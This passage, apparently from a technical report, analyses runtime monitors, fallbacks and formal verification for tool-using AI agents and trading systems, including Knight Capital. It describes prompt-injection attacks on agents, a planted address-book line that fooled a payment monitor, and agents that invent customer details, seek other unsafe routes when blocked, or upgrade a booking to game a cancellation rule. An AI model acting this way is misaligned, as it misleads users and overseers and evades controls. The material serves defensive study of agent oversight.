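Engineers can't test every sequence of actions that the alerting agent might take, but they can use a runtime monitor to check each action just before it happens. The monitor needs no list of likely situations because it checks only the run in progress. Roboticists already pair such monitors with a way to return the machine to safety, and this recovery method is the part that changes most when the system has no physical body.

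### A fallback that can still stop in time

Runtime assurance in robotics often follows a design called Simplex, which Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The main controller does the job well but is too complex to verify fully. A simple fallback controller, which engineers have verified, does the job badly or only brings the machine to a safe stop. A decision module chooses which controller's commands reach the motors.

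Suppose a neural network steers the robot from the earlier proof about braking, and the fallback applies the brakes. A state is *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the robot from hitting the wall when it takes over in that state. The decision module has to switch to the fallback before the robot reaches the last recoverable state, leaving the margin calculated earlier for the distance the robot covers between checks.

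The safety proof then covers the fallback and the decision module, both of which are small. The robot won't hit the wall whatever mistake the neural network makes, as long as the brakes and sensors work as assumed in the proof.

Each part has a counterpart in a version of the ship-watching network that can order images and place holds on ships.

| Part of the design | Robot | Ship-watching network |
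|---|---|---|
| Main controller | Neural network that steers | Alerting agent built on a language model |
| Trusted fallback | Program that brakes | Short program that cancels open orders, releases holds and passes the case to the analyst |
| Decision module | Compares the stopping distance with the distance left | Monitor that checks each tool call before it goes out |
| Recoverable state | The robot can still stop | The fallback can still undo, or make up for, what the agent has done |

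The first three are easier in software. An agent changes nothing while it waits for permission to make a call, whereas a robot keeps moving while its decision module calculates. The monitor can also block a single call and let the agent continue, so it needs the fallback less often.

### What the network can take back

The fourth row is harder. A program can take back an action by *rolling back*, which restores a saved copy of the earlier state, or by *compensating*, which means taking a further action that offsets the first. Rolling back works only on data the network controls. Compensating depends on other people's systems and rarely restores everything.

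| Action | Can the fallback take it back? |
|---|---|
| Change a ship's score in the network's own database | Yes, by rolling back, if nobody has used the new score |
| Order a satellite image | Partly: it can cancel, but the seller may charge a fee |
| Place a hold on a ship | Partly: it can release the hold, but the ship may have lost its berth |
| Send the analyst an alert | No: a correction helps only if she reads it before she acts |
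| Publish an assessment to other countries' coastguards | No |

For actions that the fallback can compensate, engineers can calculate something like a stopping distance. Suppose the network may lose at most 100 euros to cancellation fees, and each cancellation costs 30. With three open orders, the fallback could cancel them all for 90 euros. A fourth order would raise that to 120, so the monitor should block it even if the image's price is well within the budget.

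A state can also stop being recoverable simply because time passes. If the seller accepts cancellations for only thirty minutes, the fallback can't cancel a 10:00 order after 10:30, even if the agent has done nothing since placing it. The monitor therefore has to track the time as well as the agent's calls.

No fallback can retrieve a message that somebody has read. The monitor has to get the decision right before the message goes out, or the engineers have to leave time to recall it, for example by holding each assessment in an outbox for ten minutes. That delay may be acceptable for a weekly forecast but not for a ship about to enter port.

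### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor that sees only the steps taken so far, and can only stop the program, can enforce only *safety properties*. If a trace violates a safety property, it does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. "Never spend more than 1,000 euros" is a safety property, but "every hold is eventually released" is not, because however long a hold has lasted, the agent might still release it.

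Non-interference is out of reach too. It depends on comparing runs, and the monitor sees only one.

A monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce all properties, or even all safety properties. The earlier specification required an alert to reach the analyst within an hour of an unmatched detection. Missing that deadline is a definite violation, but halting the agent can't prevent it because, as Schneider pointed out, a monitor of this kind can't stop time.

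*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a more powerful monitor that can suppress an action, insert one, or hold one back and release it later. In the deadline example, such a monitor could wait 55 minutes and then send the analyst a plain alert of its own.

Monitors that edit can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties. Suppose that whenever the agent places a hold, it must also send the ship's owner a notice giving the reason. A hold without a notice is never a definite violation, because the notice may still come. An editing monitor can delay the hold until the agent has written the notice, then release both, so the port never receives a hold without a notice.

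This works only if the agent can continue without the result of the action the monitor is holding back. If the notice has to quote a reference number that the port issues with the hold, the agent waits for the number and the monitor waits for the notice. Many tool calls have this problem because agents often need to read the last result before choosing their next step.

### One policy and six events

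Suppose the network may place a hold on a ship only if the analyst authorised a hold on that ship within the past hour and hasn't withdrawn the authorisation since. In temporal logic this is

□ ∀s (hold(s) → (¬withdrawn(s) S≤60 authorised(s))).

As before, □ means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not", while ∀s means "for every ship s". The new operator, S, means "since", so p S≤60 q means that q happened at some point in the last 60 minutes and p has been true ever since.

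The monitor needs to store only the time of each ship's latest authorisation, rather than the whole trace. It deletes the entry when the analyst withdraws the authorisation or an hour has passed. In the following trace, the port's holds lapse after an hour, so the agent has to send another request to continue a hold.

| Event | Time | What happens | Authorisations in force afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
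| 1 | 10:00 | The analyst authorises a hold on the *Alba* | *Alba* until 11:00 | |
| 2 | 10:10 | She authorises a hold on the *Brise* | *Alba* until 11:00, *Brise* until 11:10 | |
| 3 | 10:15 | The agent asks to hold the *Alba* | The same | Allowed |
| 4 | 10:30 | She withdraws the authorisation for the *Brise* | *Alba* until 11:00 | |
| 5 | 10:40 | The agent asks to hold the *Brise* | The same | Blocked |
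| 6 | 11:20 | The agent asks to hold the *Alba* again | None | Blocked |

The agent makes the same request at events 3 and 6, and the two differ only in what happened before them. A filter that checks each call by itself would have to allow both or block both.

The monitor depends on a trace that records the time of each event, the analyst's decisions, the name of the ship, and every attempt to place a hold. If the analyst withdraws an authorisation by telephone and nobody records the withdrawal, the monitor allows a hold she has forbidden. If the agent can reach the port's booking system by another route, its requests can bypass the monitor.

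### Does blocking produce safe results?

Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to make agents follow rules. One system in their survey, AgentSpec, prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code, and checking a rule took milliseconds. However, the guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. The survey also compares the runtime overhead of six enforcement systems, but five of them have no reported figure for the delay they add.

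The survey also describes a "verifier tax". It reports a study in which a verifier blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The survey attributes this to blocked agents looking for other unsafe routes to the same goal. If that were generally true, a monitor on the ship-watching network would prevent individual bad calls without making the network much safer.

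The figures come from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers and has to follow a written company policy. Each of 165 tasks was run three times with every combination of two small open models and three set-ups, for a total of 2,970 episodes. In the simplest set-up, the model called tools directly. In the other two, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that could reject an action up to three times, after which the last proposal went through. The verifier received explicit policy rules in only one of these two set-ups, and the table compares that one with the simplest set-up.

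| Model and customers | Completed, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was below 3% without any verifier, and it didn't fall in any row when the researchers added one. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the table doesn't show that the verifier helped much, but it also doesn't support the survey's summary that enforcement reduces safe success. Sah and colleagues themselves use "tax" mainly to mean the extra computing. The set-ups with a planner and verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

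The 94% also needs careful interpretation. It applies to one model with retail customers, and 93.7% of that model's episodes in that setting contained a "data integrity" violation, usually an invented customer or order number. In one example, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted the invented details, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

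Blocking can't have caused that shortcut, because it happened in the set-up with no verifier. A verifier might not have stopped it, because its instructions were to approve any tool that searches for data, and the agent had put the invented name into a search. The 94% and the 93.7% therefore probably measure different kinds of violation.

The second figure may also be too high, because the audit counted any identifier that the agent hadn't retrieved from the company's system. Read literally, that includes genuine order numbers that customers had typed in.

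The study is still useful evidence about one kind of monitor, a small language model that judges another copy of itself. Such a verifier isn't a monitor in Schneider's sense, because it can misread the rule. Sah and colleagues propose replacing part of it with ordinary code that rejects any identifier not found earlier in the session, which would have caught John Doe.

Blocking an action can even help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that running fixed checks before each action raised task success on a benchmark whose tools permit actions that the policy forbids. Without the checks, an agent could silently corrupt the data and make the task impossible to complete. In Simplex terms, the checks kept the agent in states from which it could recover.

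In the study by Sah and colleagues, episodes without tool errors succeeded 18.7% of the time when the verifier rejected something and 21.3% of the time when it rejected nothing. The gap is small, and the episodes with rejections may have been harder to begin with.

### What the trace records

A monitor can't use information that nobody recorded, even if it applies its rules perfectly. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic. They ran no agents, so the results show what a monitor would have flagged but not how an agent would have reacted.

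They wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one type of risky action, such as deleting data, paying money or sending information out. They applied these to runs of GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark in which attackers try to redirect an agent. The rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 runs with no attack. On STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that each build up to a harmful step through harmless-looking calls, the rules flagged 71.8%.

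Temporal logic contributed almost nothing to those results. In AgentDojo, the agent gets one user message at the start and cannot ask for approval afterwards, so the recorded runs contain no approvals. A rule that requires earlier approval therefore flags every action of the risky type, as a list of keywords would. In the banking tasks, where the agent's job is to pay people, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of innocent runs.

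The payment rule did better when it used more of the history. Kekatos and colleagues changed it to flag a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in the customer's account data. The table shows results for this rule alone on the banking tasks.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Innocent runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag any payment without an earlier approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Flag a payment to an unknown recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |

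The last column is based on only 25 innocent runs, so the improvement for GPT-4o alone could be chance. But across 700 innocent banking runs by all the recorded models, the second rule removed 75 false alarms. It can't add any, because it only flags things the first rule also flags.

The second rule also gives attackers a new target. The researchers added one line to the data the agent had read, formatted like an address book entry and naming the attacker's account. This made 94% of the flagged payments look as if they went to a known recipient. The researchers then tightened the rule to trust a name only if it came from a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines got past this version, and it flagged the same number of attacks and innocent runs as before. The stricter rule does part of what the information-flow labels in CaMeL do, which is to tag each value with its source.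 An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still defeat it.

The loose rule and the strict rule gave identical results on data without attackers, so an evaluation that used only ordinary traffic would have rated them equal. The ship-watching network has the same problem, since a smuggler can falsify a port document.

None of the collections Kekatos and colleagues examined records real times, so they couldn't test the policy about holds on ships and had to write their own logs to show that MonPoly can handle time limits. Approvals are more common in τ-bench, where the user gave permission before the agent changed any data in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. In STAC, the user gave permission before the harmful step in 0.6% of runs. However, τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many a monitor would catch.

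The engineers of the ship-watching network have an advantage here, because they decide what their own programs record. Kekatos and colleagues list twelve fields that each event should have, including the time, the object, the recipient, the source, an approval number, and the state before and after. Adding these fields takes little effort while the programs are running but is often impossible afterwards.

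### Full conformance to which rules?

The strongest claim of 2026 comes from He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, who combined a monitor with a plan that a program checks in advance. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model writes a plan as a set of states, with the tool call and the conditions for moving from each state to the next.
2. A verifier called Dafny checks that every path through the plan follows the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. If a check fails, the model repairs the plan, up to eight times.
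3. The agent carries out the task with the plan as a guide. Before each tool call, a monitor adds the call to the trace and tests whether any rule would be broken.
4. If the monitor blocks a call, it gives the reason, and the plan shows the agent what it could do instead.

For example, an airline agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer hasn't already flown part of it. If the agent tries to cancel first, the monitor blocks the call and names the missing check. Once the agent makes the check and tries again, the monitor allows the cancellation.

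The plan also covers some requirements that a monitor can't enforce by blocking calls. For example, the agent must read a file back after writing it. No single call breaks this rule, so the verifier checks that every successful path through the plan includes the read, and the monitor checks for unmet obligations at the end of the task.

He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks with four language models. It broke no rules, and its average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative, where success meant completing the task without breaking a rule. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models.

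| Tasks | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without breaking a rule, no guardrail | Completed with Soteria (no rules broken) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customers (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail customers (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and terminal (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The gain in the first two rows is far too large to come only from not counting the unguarded agent's violations. The plan also seems to help by making the agent act. Without a plan, Opus often looked up everything it needed for a retail exchange and then passed the customer to a human. In the third row, the guarded agent completed fewer tasks than the unguarded one, and the comparison favours the guarded agent only because the unguarded one broke so many rules.

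These results are evidence against a general verifier tax. On the airline tasks, He and colleagues added their components one at a time for two of the models. When they added the monitor, the share of tasks completed, including those completed with violations, rose from 54% to 60% for one model and stayed at 62% for the other. So blocking did not reduce completions on balance, although the agents already had a plan to fall back on.

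The factor of 1.7 is based on one attempt per task. When the researchers ran the airline tasks five times with the smallest GPT model, the system averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. To save money, they allowed only three repairs per plan in these runs, which may have lowered the system's average. In the same runs, a guardrail that asks a language model to judge each call raised the share of tasks without violations from 65.2% to only 74.0%, while AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules, reached 91.2%.

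The 100% score shows that the monitor works, but it doesn't show that the agents followed the company's policy as its managers would understand it. The researchers scored violations against the same formal rules that the monitor enforces. A monitor that blocks every call that would break a rule will score 100% on that rule unless it has a bug. Whether the agents also followed the policy depends on whether the formal rules match it.

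### Who translated the policy?

A language model drafted that system's 98 rules, and the researchers checked them by hand, which took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks. They also corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones "while auditing the results". This is sensible engineering, and a company would do the same, but it means that the final rules were informed by the test results. The paper does not report how many errors the first check missed.

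One of the paper's examples shows how a rule that looks correct can leave a gap. An unguarded agent upgraded a customer to business class to make the reservation eligible for cancellation, a workaround that the researchers say the policy doesn't permit. The published eligibility rule accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup showed to be in business class. On its own, that rule would let through an agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and then cancelled it.

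There is little evidence about how often such gaps occur. Dantas and colleagues report that language models produce grammatical temporal-logic formulas more than 90% of the time, but they found no study that kept the share of formulas with the wrong meaning below 10% across open-ended tasks. The much lower figures quoted earlier, in which about a quarter to a third of translations were correct, are for planning problems rather than rules about tool calls.

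Engineers can also make mistakes when they match the words in a rule to the names of real tools. Kekatos and colleagues did this with keywords, and the keyword "ack", which was meant to identify approvals, also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. After they fixed this and a similar error, the share of AgentDojo attacks they detected rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. Three independently written monitors agreed on all 347 STAC attacks that the rules flagged, so the errors probably came from what the researchers gave the monitoring software, not from the software itself.

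The policy about holds on ships is easy to get wrong in the same way. A language model might translate "place a hold only if the analyst has authorised it" as

□(hold → ♦authorised),

where ♦ means "now or at some earlier point". The formula looks right, but it no longer mentions which ship the authorisation was for, when the analyst gave it, or whether she withdrew it. In the six-event trace it would allow all three requests, because she had authorised *a* hold at 10:00.

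The analyst can read the trace even if she can't read either formula. The engineers could show her the three requests without the monitor's verdicts, ask which ones the network should have allowed, and compare her answers with those verdicts. A few dozen short traces like this, including some where she hesitates, would test the translation more directly than rereading the formulas. They would also reveal questions the written policy doesn't settle, such as whether a colleague's authorisation counts.

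### Orders are easier to monitor than alerts

Monitors suit systems that act digitally, because a tool call has a definite form, with a tool, an object and perhaps an amount. Many of the rules concern permission: who approved the action, how much it costs, and what has to happen first. Pre-trade limits on share orders are checks of this kind. A monitor can check these rules against the trace without domain knowledge of, for example, shipping or share trading.

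An advisory system's only calls are those that send information to somebody, and its worst faults are in the content of that information. A monitor can check that an alert has a time and a source, that it isn't a duplicate, and that the agent has sent no more than twenty that day. It can also check that the sighting was labeled "corroborated" when the alert went out, but not whether the ship is actually hiding.

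Kekatos and colleagues measured something close to this limit with R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Most of the unsafe records involve content, such as misinformation, bad advice or leaked private details. The five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is not much better than flagging at random.

The engineers could add a language model to judge the content of each alert. This might catch some faults, but the model may make the same mistakes as the agent, particularly if both are the same model. Its verdicts would also lack the guarantees that make a monitor attractive.

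A fallback is also harder to design for an advisory system. When a monitor blocks an order for an image, the network is usually no worse off than before. When it blocks an alert, the analyst may assume that there was nothing to report. A monitor that wrongly suppresses alerts causes the errors of omission that automation bias makes hard to notice.

For alerts, the fallback should therefore give the analyst less information rather than none. If an alert fails a check, a simple program could show the analyst the raw satellite detection and transponder report, marked as unassessed. If the agent stops working altogether, the same program could apply the old rule of reporting any ship whose transponder has been silent for six hours. That rule misses clever smugglers and flags some innocent fishermen, but engineers can verify it, and the analyst knows what it means.

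## What do regulators and standards require of software-only systems, and has it worked?

In share trading, the law already requires monitors that can block an order. US brokers have had to use them since 2011, so automated trading is a real-world test of rules for software without a body. One well-documented failure happened in the US rule's second year.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a broker whose trades made up about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its program SMARS took a customer's order (the *parent* order), split it into smaller *child* orders and sent those to exchanges. SMARS seems to have followed fixed rules, so it would count as automated rather than autonomous under some of the definitions given earlier. It still committed large sums without a human approving each order.

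The following account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once a parent order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
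3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked.
5. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer registered the completed trades.

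The faulty code turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades within 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute, which took it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Other investors were affected too. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

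The invariant that SMARS needed is simple. Let Q be the number of shares in a parent order, f the number already traded, and o the number in child orders that are still open. SMARS should send another q shares only if

f + o + q ≤ Q.

This is the earlier budget proof with shares instead of euros. After 2005, Power Peg behaved as if f were always zero. A model checker could have found the fault only if someone had included a function that Knight no longer used. A proof about the new code would have applied only to the seven servers running it.

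### The controls that failed

Knight had controls on orders before they reached SMARS, but too few on the orders SMARS sent out. Nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. One price control covered child orders, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, as all 212 orders were.

The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit would have taken effect almost at once. Managers watched the account fill up on a display that showed neither the limit nor any alert and became inaccurate when trading was heavy.

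Knight's staff also had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them when they arrived.

The attempted repair made things worse. Engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and Power Peg then started on those as well, because incoming orders still carried the reused flag that triggered it in the old code. A rollback is safe only if the older version can handle the inputs it will now receive. Runtime assurance depends on a fallback that engineers have verified in advance, but Knight's staff improvised theirs while the system was still trading.

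Knight had an earlier, smaller accident in October 2011, when it used test data in a weekend recovery exercise and one trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved but didn't examine whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### The US and EU rules

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or give others that access. The SEC adopted it in November 2010 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), and most of it applied from July 2011. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would exceed a credit or capital limit, that have an implausible price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. The broker must generally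 control these checks itself, review them at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify that they comply.

The rule doesn't mention testing new code or installing it correctly, but the SEC found that Knight's failures in both breached the rule's general duty to manage the risks of market access. This reading makes the rule more useful, but it also means a broker can't learn everything it must do from the list of specific controls.

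RTS 6, the EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017), covers more of a program's lifecycle. A self-assessment template from the Dutch markets regulator, AFM, lists the RTS 6 articles on pre-trade controls and real-time monitoring. The table matches the main duties to verification techniques and compares them with the Knight case. RTS 6 never applied to that case, so the last column is partly a judgement about what its duties might have changed.

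| Duty | Source | Closest technique | Relevance to Knight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before use, away from live systems | RTS 6, Articles 5 and 7 | Sandbox testing | Nobody retested Power Peg after the 2005 change |
| Check that the program works with the exchange's systems | RTS 6, Article 6 | Conformance testing | Little, since the exchanges accepted the orders |
| Set limits on orders, positions and markets before deployment | RTS 6, Article 8 | Operating domain, which a monitor could enforce | An enforced limit on orders could have stopped Power Peg early |
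| Block erroneous orders and those over a limit | US rule; pre-trade controls in RTS 6, Article 15 | Runtime monitor | Knight had no adequate check after SMARS |
| Review every material change | RTS 6, Article 11 | Repeated verification of the changed system | A second technician could have noticed the missed server |
| Test each year at twice the recent peak volume | RTS 6, Article 10 | Stress testing | A test might have exposed the inaccurate display |
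| Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once | RTS 6, Article 12 | Trusted fallback | Staff had no procedure for disconnecting SMARS |
| Review the whole arrangement each year | US rule; RTS 6, Article 9 | Safety case, loosely | Knight's reviews never considered a fault inside SMARS |

The *kill function* in Article 12 cancels orders that haven't yet led to a trade, but it can't reverse a completed trade. Cancelling open orders wouldn't have helped Knight much while SMARS kept sending new ones. RTS 6 separately requires firms to use development and testing methods that let them switch off a program when necessary.

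RTS 6 also requires testing of programs that place orders themselves, but not of programs that only decide what to buy or sell and leave people to place the orders by non-automated means. The European Commission based the testing duties on a program's possible effect on the market, and having a person place the orders does slow trading down. But the experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that the person will catch a wrong recommendation.

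Neither set of rules requires a proof or states how much testing is enough. Aesthetic Integration, which sells verification software for finance, complained that no financial regulator had defined "sufficient testing" precisely, while aviation regulators set exact requirements for critical algorithms. The company stood to gain from stricter rules, but the text of the rules supports its point. Article 10 sets numbers for a stress test, but a program that handles twice the usual volume can still send the wrong orders.

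### What the enforcement record shows

Knight concluded from its own review that it met the US rule, but staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. In the terms used here, Knight verified its controls but did not validate them, because it never asked whether they were the right ones. The chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying, rather than that it complied, and according to the SEC he didn't notice the difference.

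Self-assessment is therefore a weak safeguard if it starts from the controls a firm already has. A better review would start from a failure, such as "SMARS sends the same order endlessly", and look for whatever would stop it. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes regular tests of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's certificate. Such tests would help only if they included unexpected faults.

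Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the risk of a similar loss probably gives brokers a stronger reason to be careful than the penalty does. Knight lacked several of the required controls, so the case shows that a large firm can still be out of compliance a year after a rule takes effect, but it isn't good evidence that the controls themselves fail.

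Controls did exist in a later case. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the firm in 2024, found that the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which worked as designed and sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The controls prevented most of the possible damage, but none of them rejected the whole basket.

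These cases can't show how often the rules work, because regulators publish the failures they punish, while an order that a monitor rejects usually leaves no public record. A fair estimate would require the number of erroneous orders that firms blocked as well as the number that got through. The engineers of the ship-watching network could record both blocked and missed errors from the first day.

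### Proofs about trading venues

Formal methods have made more progress with trading venues than with the programs that send them orders. Passmore and Ignatovich (2017) argued in *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms* that finance needs such methods, and they set out open problems. Their company, Aesthetic Integration, built Imandra, a programming language and automated prover. Engineers use it to model a system and check whether the model can ever break a stated rule.

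Their running example is a *dark pool*, a private venue that doesn't display its orders to the public, which the Swiss bank UBS operated. UBS had settled with the SEC for about $14 million in 2015, partly because the pool accepted prices in fractions of a cent that the rules forbade. Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Case Study*, modelled the pool from its public filing in about 800 lines of code. They wrote four requirements:

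- The order book never contains an order at a forbidden price.
- Only the restrictions listed in the filing can stop two compatible orders from trading.
- The ranking of orders is *transitive*, so if one order ranks above a second and the second above a third, the first also ranks above the third.
- Of two otherwise equal orders, the one with the better price trades first.

They reported counterexamples to the last two. For the first two, they explained how to state and check the requirement but reported no finished proof. The ranking counterexample has three orders, all at an effective price of 10.0. Two of them are *conditional indications*, which express interest in a trade and lead to an invitation from the venue.

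| Order | Type | Arrival time | Rule that puts it above another order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 237 | Above order 2, because an ordinary order beats a conditional one with the same price and time |
| 2 | Conditional | 237 | Above order 3, because conditional orders rank by size before time |
| 3 | Conditional | 236 | Above order 1, because it arrived earlier |

Each rule seems reasonable, but together they rank the orders in a circle. A sorting program that follows them may give different results depending on where it starts. Data on completed trades would hardly reveal this, but Imandra rejected the ranking within two seconds.

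The counterexample to the fourth requirement had a different cause. Clients could choose a setting that stopped certain orders from trading under some market conditions, so a better-priced order might have to wait. This looks more like an incomplete requirement than a fault in the pool, as do most of the violations Katz and colleagues found.

Ignatovich and Passmore hadn't consulted UBS or seen the pool's code, so the circular ranking is a fault in the filing as they read it and may never have affected a trade. They also wrote the study for a UBS competition, to promote their own product. But the fault is easy to confirm by hand, and a public description that contradicts itself is a problem even if the program works.

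The second requirement compares two situations that agree on every listed restriction. The orders must trade in both or in neither. It has the same form as non-interference, so looking at one trade at a time can't establish it. In Passmore (2017), in *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms, Progress and Prospects*, a similar check on the rules of the SIX Swiss Exchange asks whether a client's identity can affect the price. Let S and S′ be two situations that are the same except for the client identifiers. The requirement is

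MatchPrice(S) = MatchPrice(S′).

Imandra found a counterexample to the first version, but the property held after a revision. The earlier requirement that a ship's flag shouldn't affect its suspicion score has the same form.

### Checking a real exchange against a proved program

Garg, Raja and colleagues (2024), who had no product to sell, have since tested a related idea on real trades. *Double Auctions* studies the *call auctions* that many exchanges hold when trading opens. The exchange collects orders for a while, then matches as many shares as it can at a single price. The result must also be fair, meaning an order can trade only if every more competitive order on its side has traded in full. If two orders have the same price, the earlier one is more competitive.

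Garg and colleagues wrote a matching program and proved in Coq, a proof assistant, that it always meets these requirements. The proof took about 9,000 lines. They also proved that any two fair results with the same total volume give each order the same number of shares. An exchange can therefore keep its own unproved program, and anyone with the data can compare its results with the proved program's, order by order.

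Suppose two people want to buy and one wants to sell:

| Order | Price limit | Shares in the proved program's result | Shares in the exchange's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A, 100 shares | At most €10.20 | 100 | 50 |
| Buyer B, 100 shares | At most €10.10 | 50 | 100 |
| Seller C, 150 shares | At least €10.00 | 150 | 150 |

Both results trade 150 shares, but the exchange has treated A unfairly. If the data are correct, the theorem guarantees that such a difference is a violation rather than another acceptable answer.

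Garg and colleagues ran this comparison for one day's auctions in the 100 largest stocks on an exchange they don't name. The checker flagged three auctions. In each, the exchange had failed to match a sell order with no price limit. The researchers suspect that the exchange's system had altered those orders during the auction, perhaps under a rule they didn't know about. The anomalies were real, but the check couldn't show whether they were faults in the exchange or gaps in the specification.

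This method suits a task with only one correct answer for each order. In the ship-watching network, that includes tasks such as discarding duplicates that carry the same report number, but not deciding which ships deserve the analyst's attention.

Verifying a trading venue also does not cover the programs that trade on it. A perfectly verified venue would still have carried out Knight's unwanted trades, because each order was valid on its own. Venues are automated rather than autonomous, and engineers can formalise their published rules, but a program that decides what to trade has no comparable rulebook apart from the limits placed on it.

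### Where other rules draw the line

Outside finance, some rules depend on whether a system can cause physical damage. IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This includes a missed alert that leads to a drowning, but probably not a trading loss or a false accusation against a ship's owner. The IEEE transparency standard described earlier does include economic and reputational harm. Engineers who apply IEC 61508 to an advisory system may therefore leave out most of what can go wrong, so they should extend the definition before they list hazards.

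The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, doesn't apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities. It also wouldn't normally cover an intelligence network that only sends assessments, because such a network isn't a weapon system. Other policies may still apply to software that falls outside the directive or the narrow scope of the department's 2025 test guidebook.

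The EU AI Act instead classifies systems mainly by their use. Its high-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment, and some tasks in law enforcement and border control, none of which requires a body. Whether the ship-watching network would qualify depends on its exact purpose, and the act doesn't cover systems used only for defence or national security. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. They must also design systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. This oversight requirement addresses advisory systems more directly than the trading rules do.

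There is no record yet of how well these duties work. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The act focuses more on what providers must achieve than on how they should check it. ISO/IEC 42119-3, part of an international series on testing AI, gives guidance on verifying and validating AI systems through formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Such guidance can help the network's engineers choose a method, but they still have to write the requirement.

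### Certification by someone else

Regulators have to decide who checks a system as well as what to check. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as a decision by an independent body that a system complies with regulations. By that definition, neither the certificate from Knight's chief executive nor a firm's own validation report under RTS 6 is certification.

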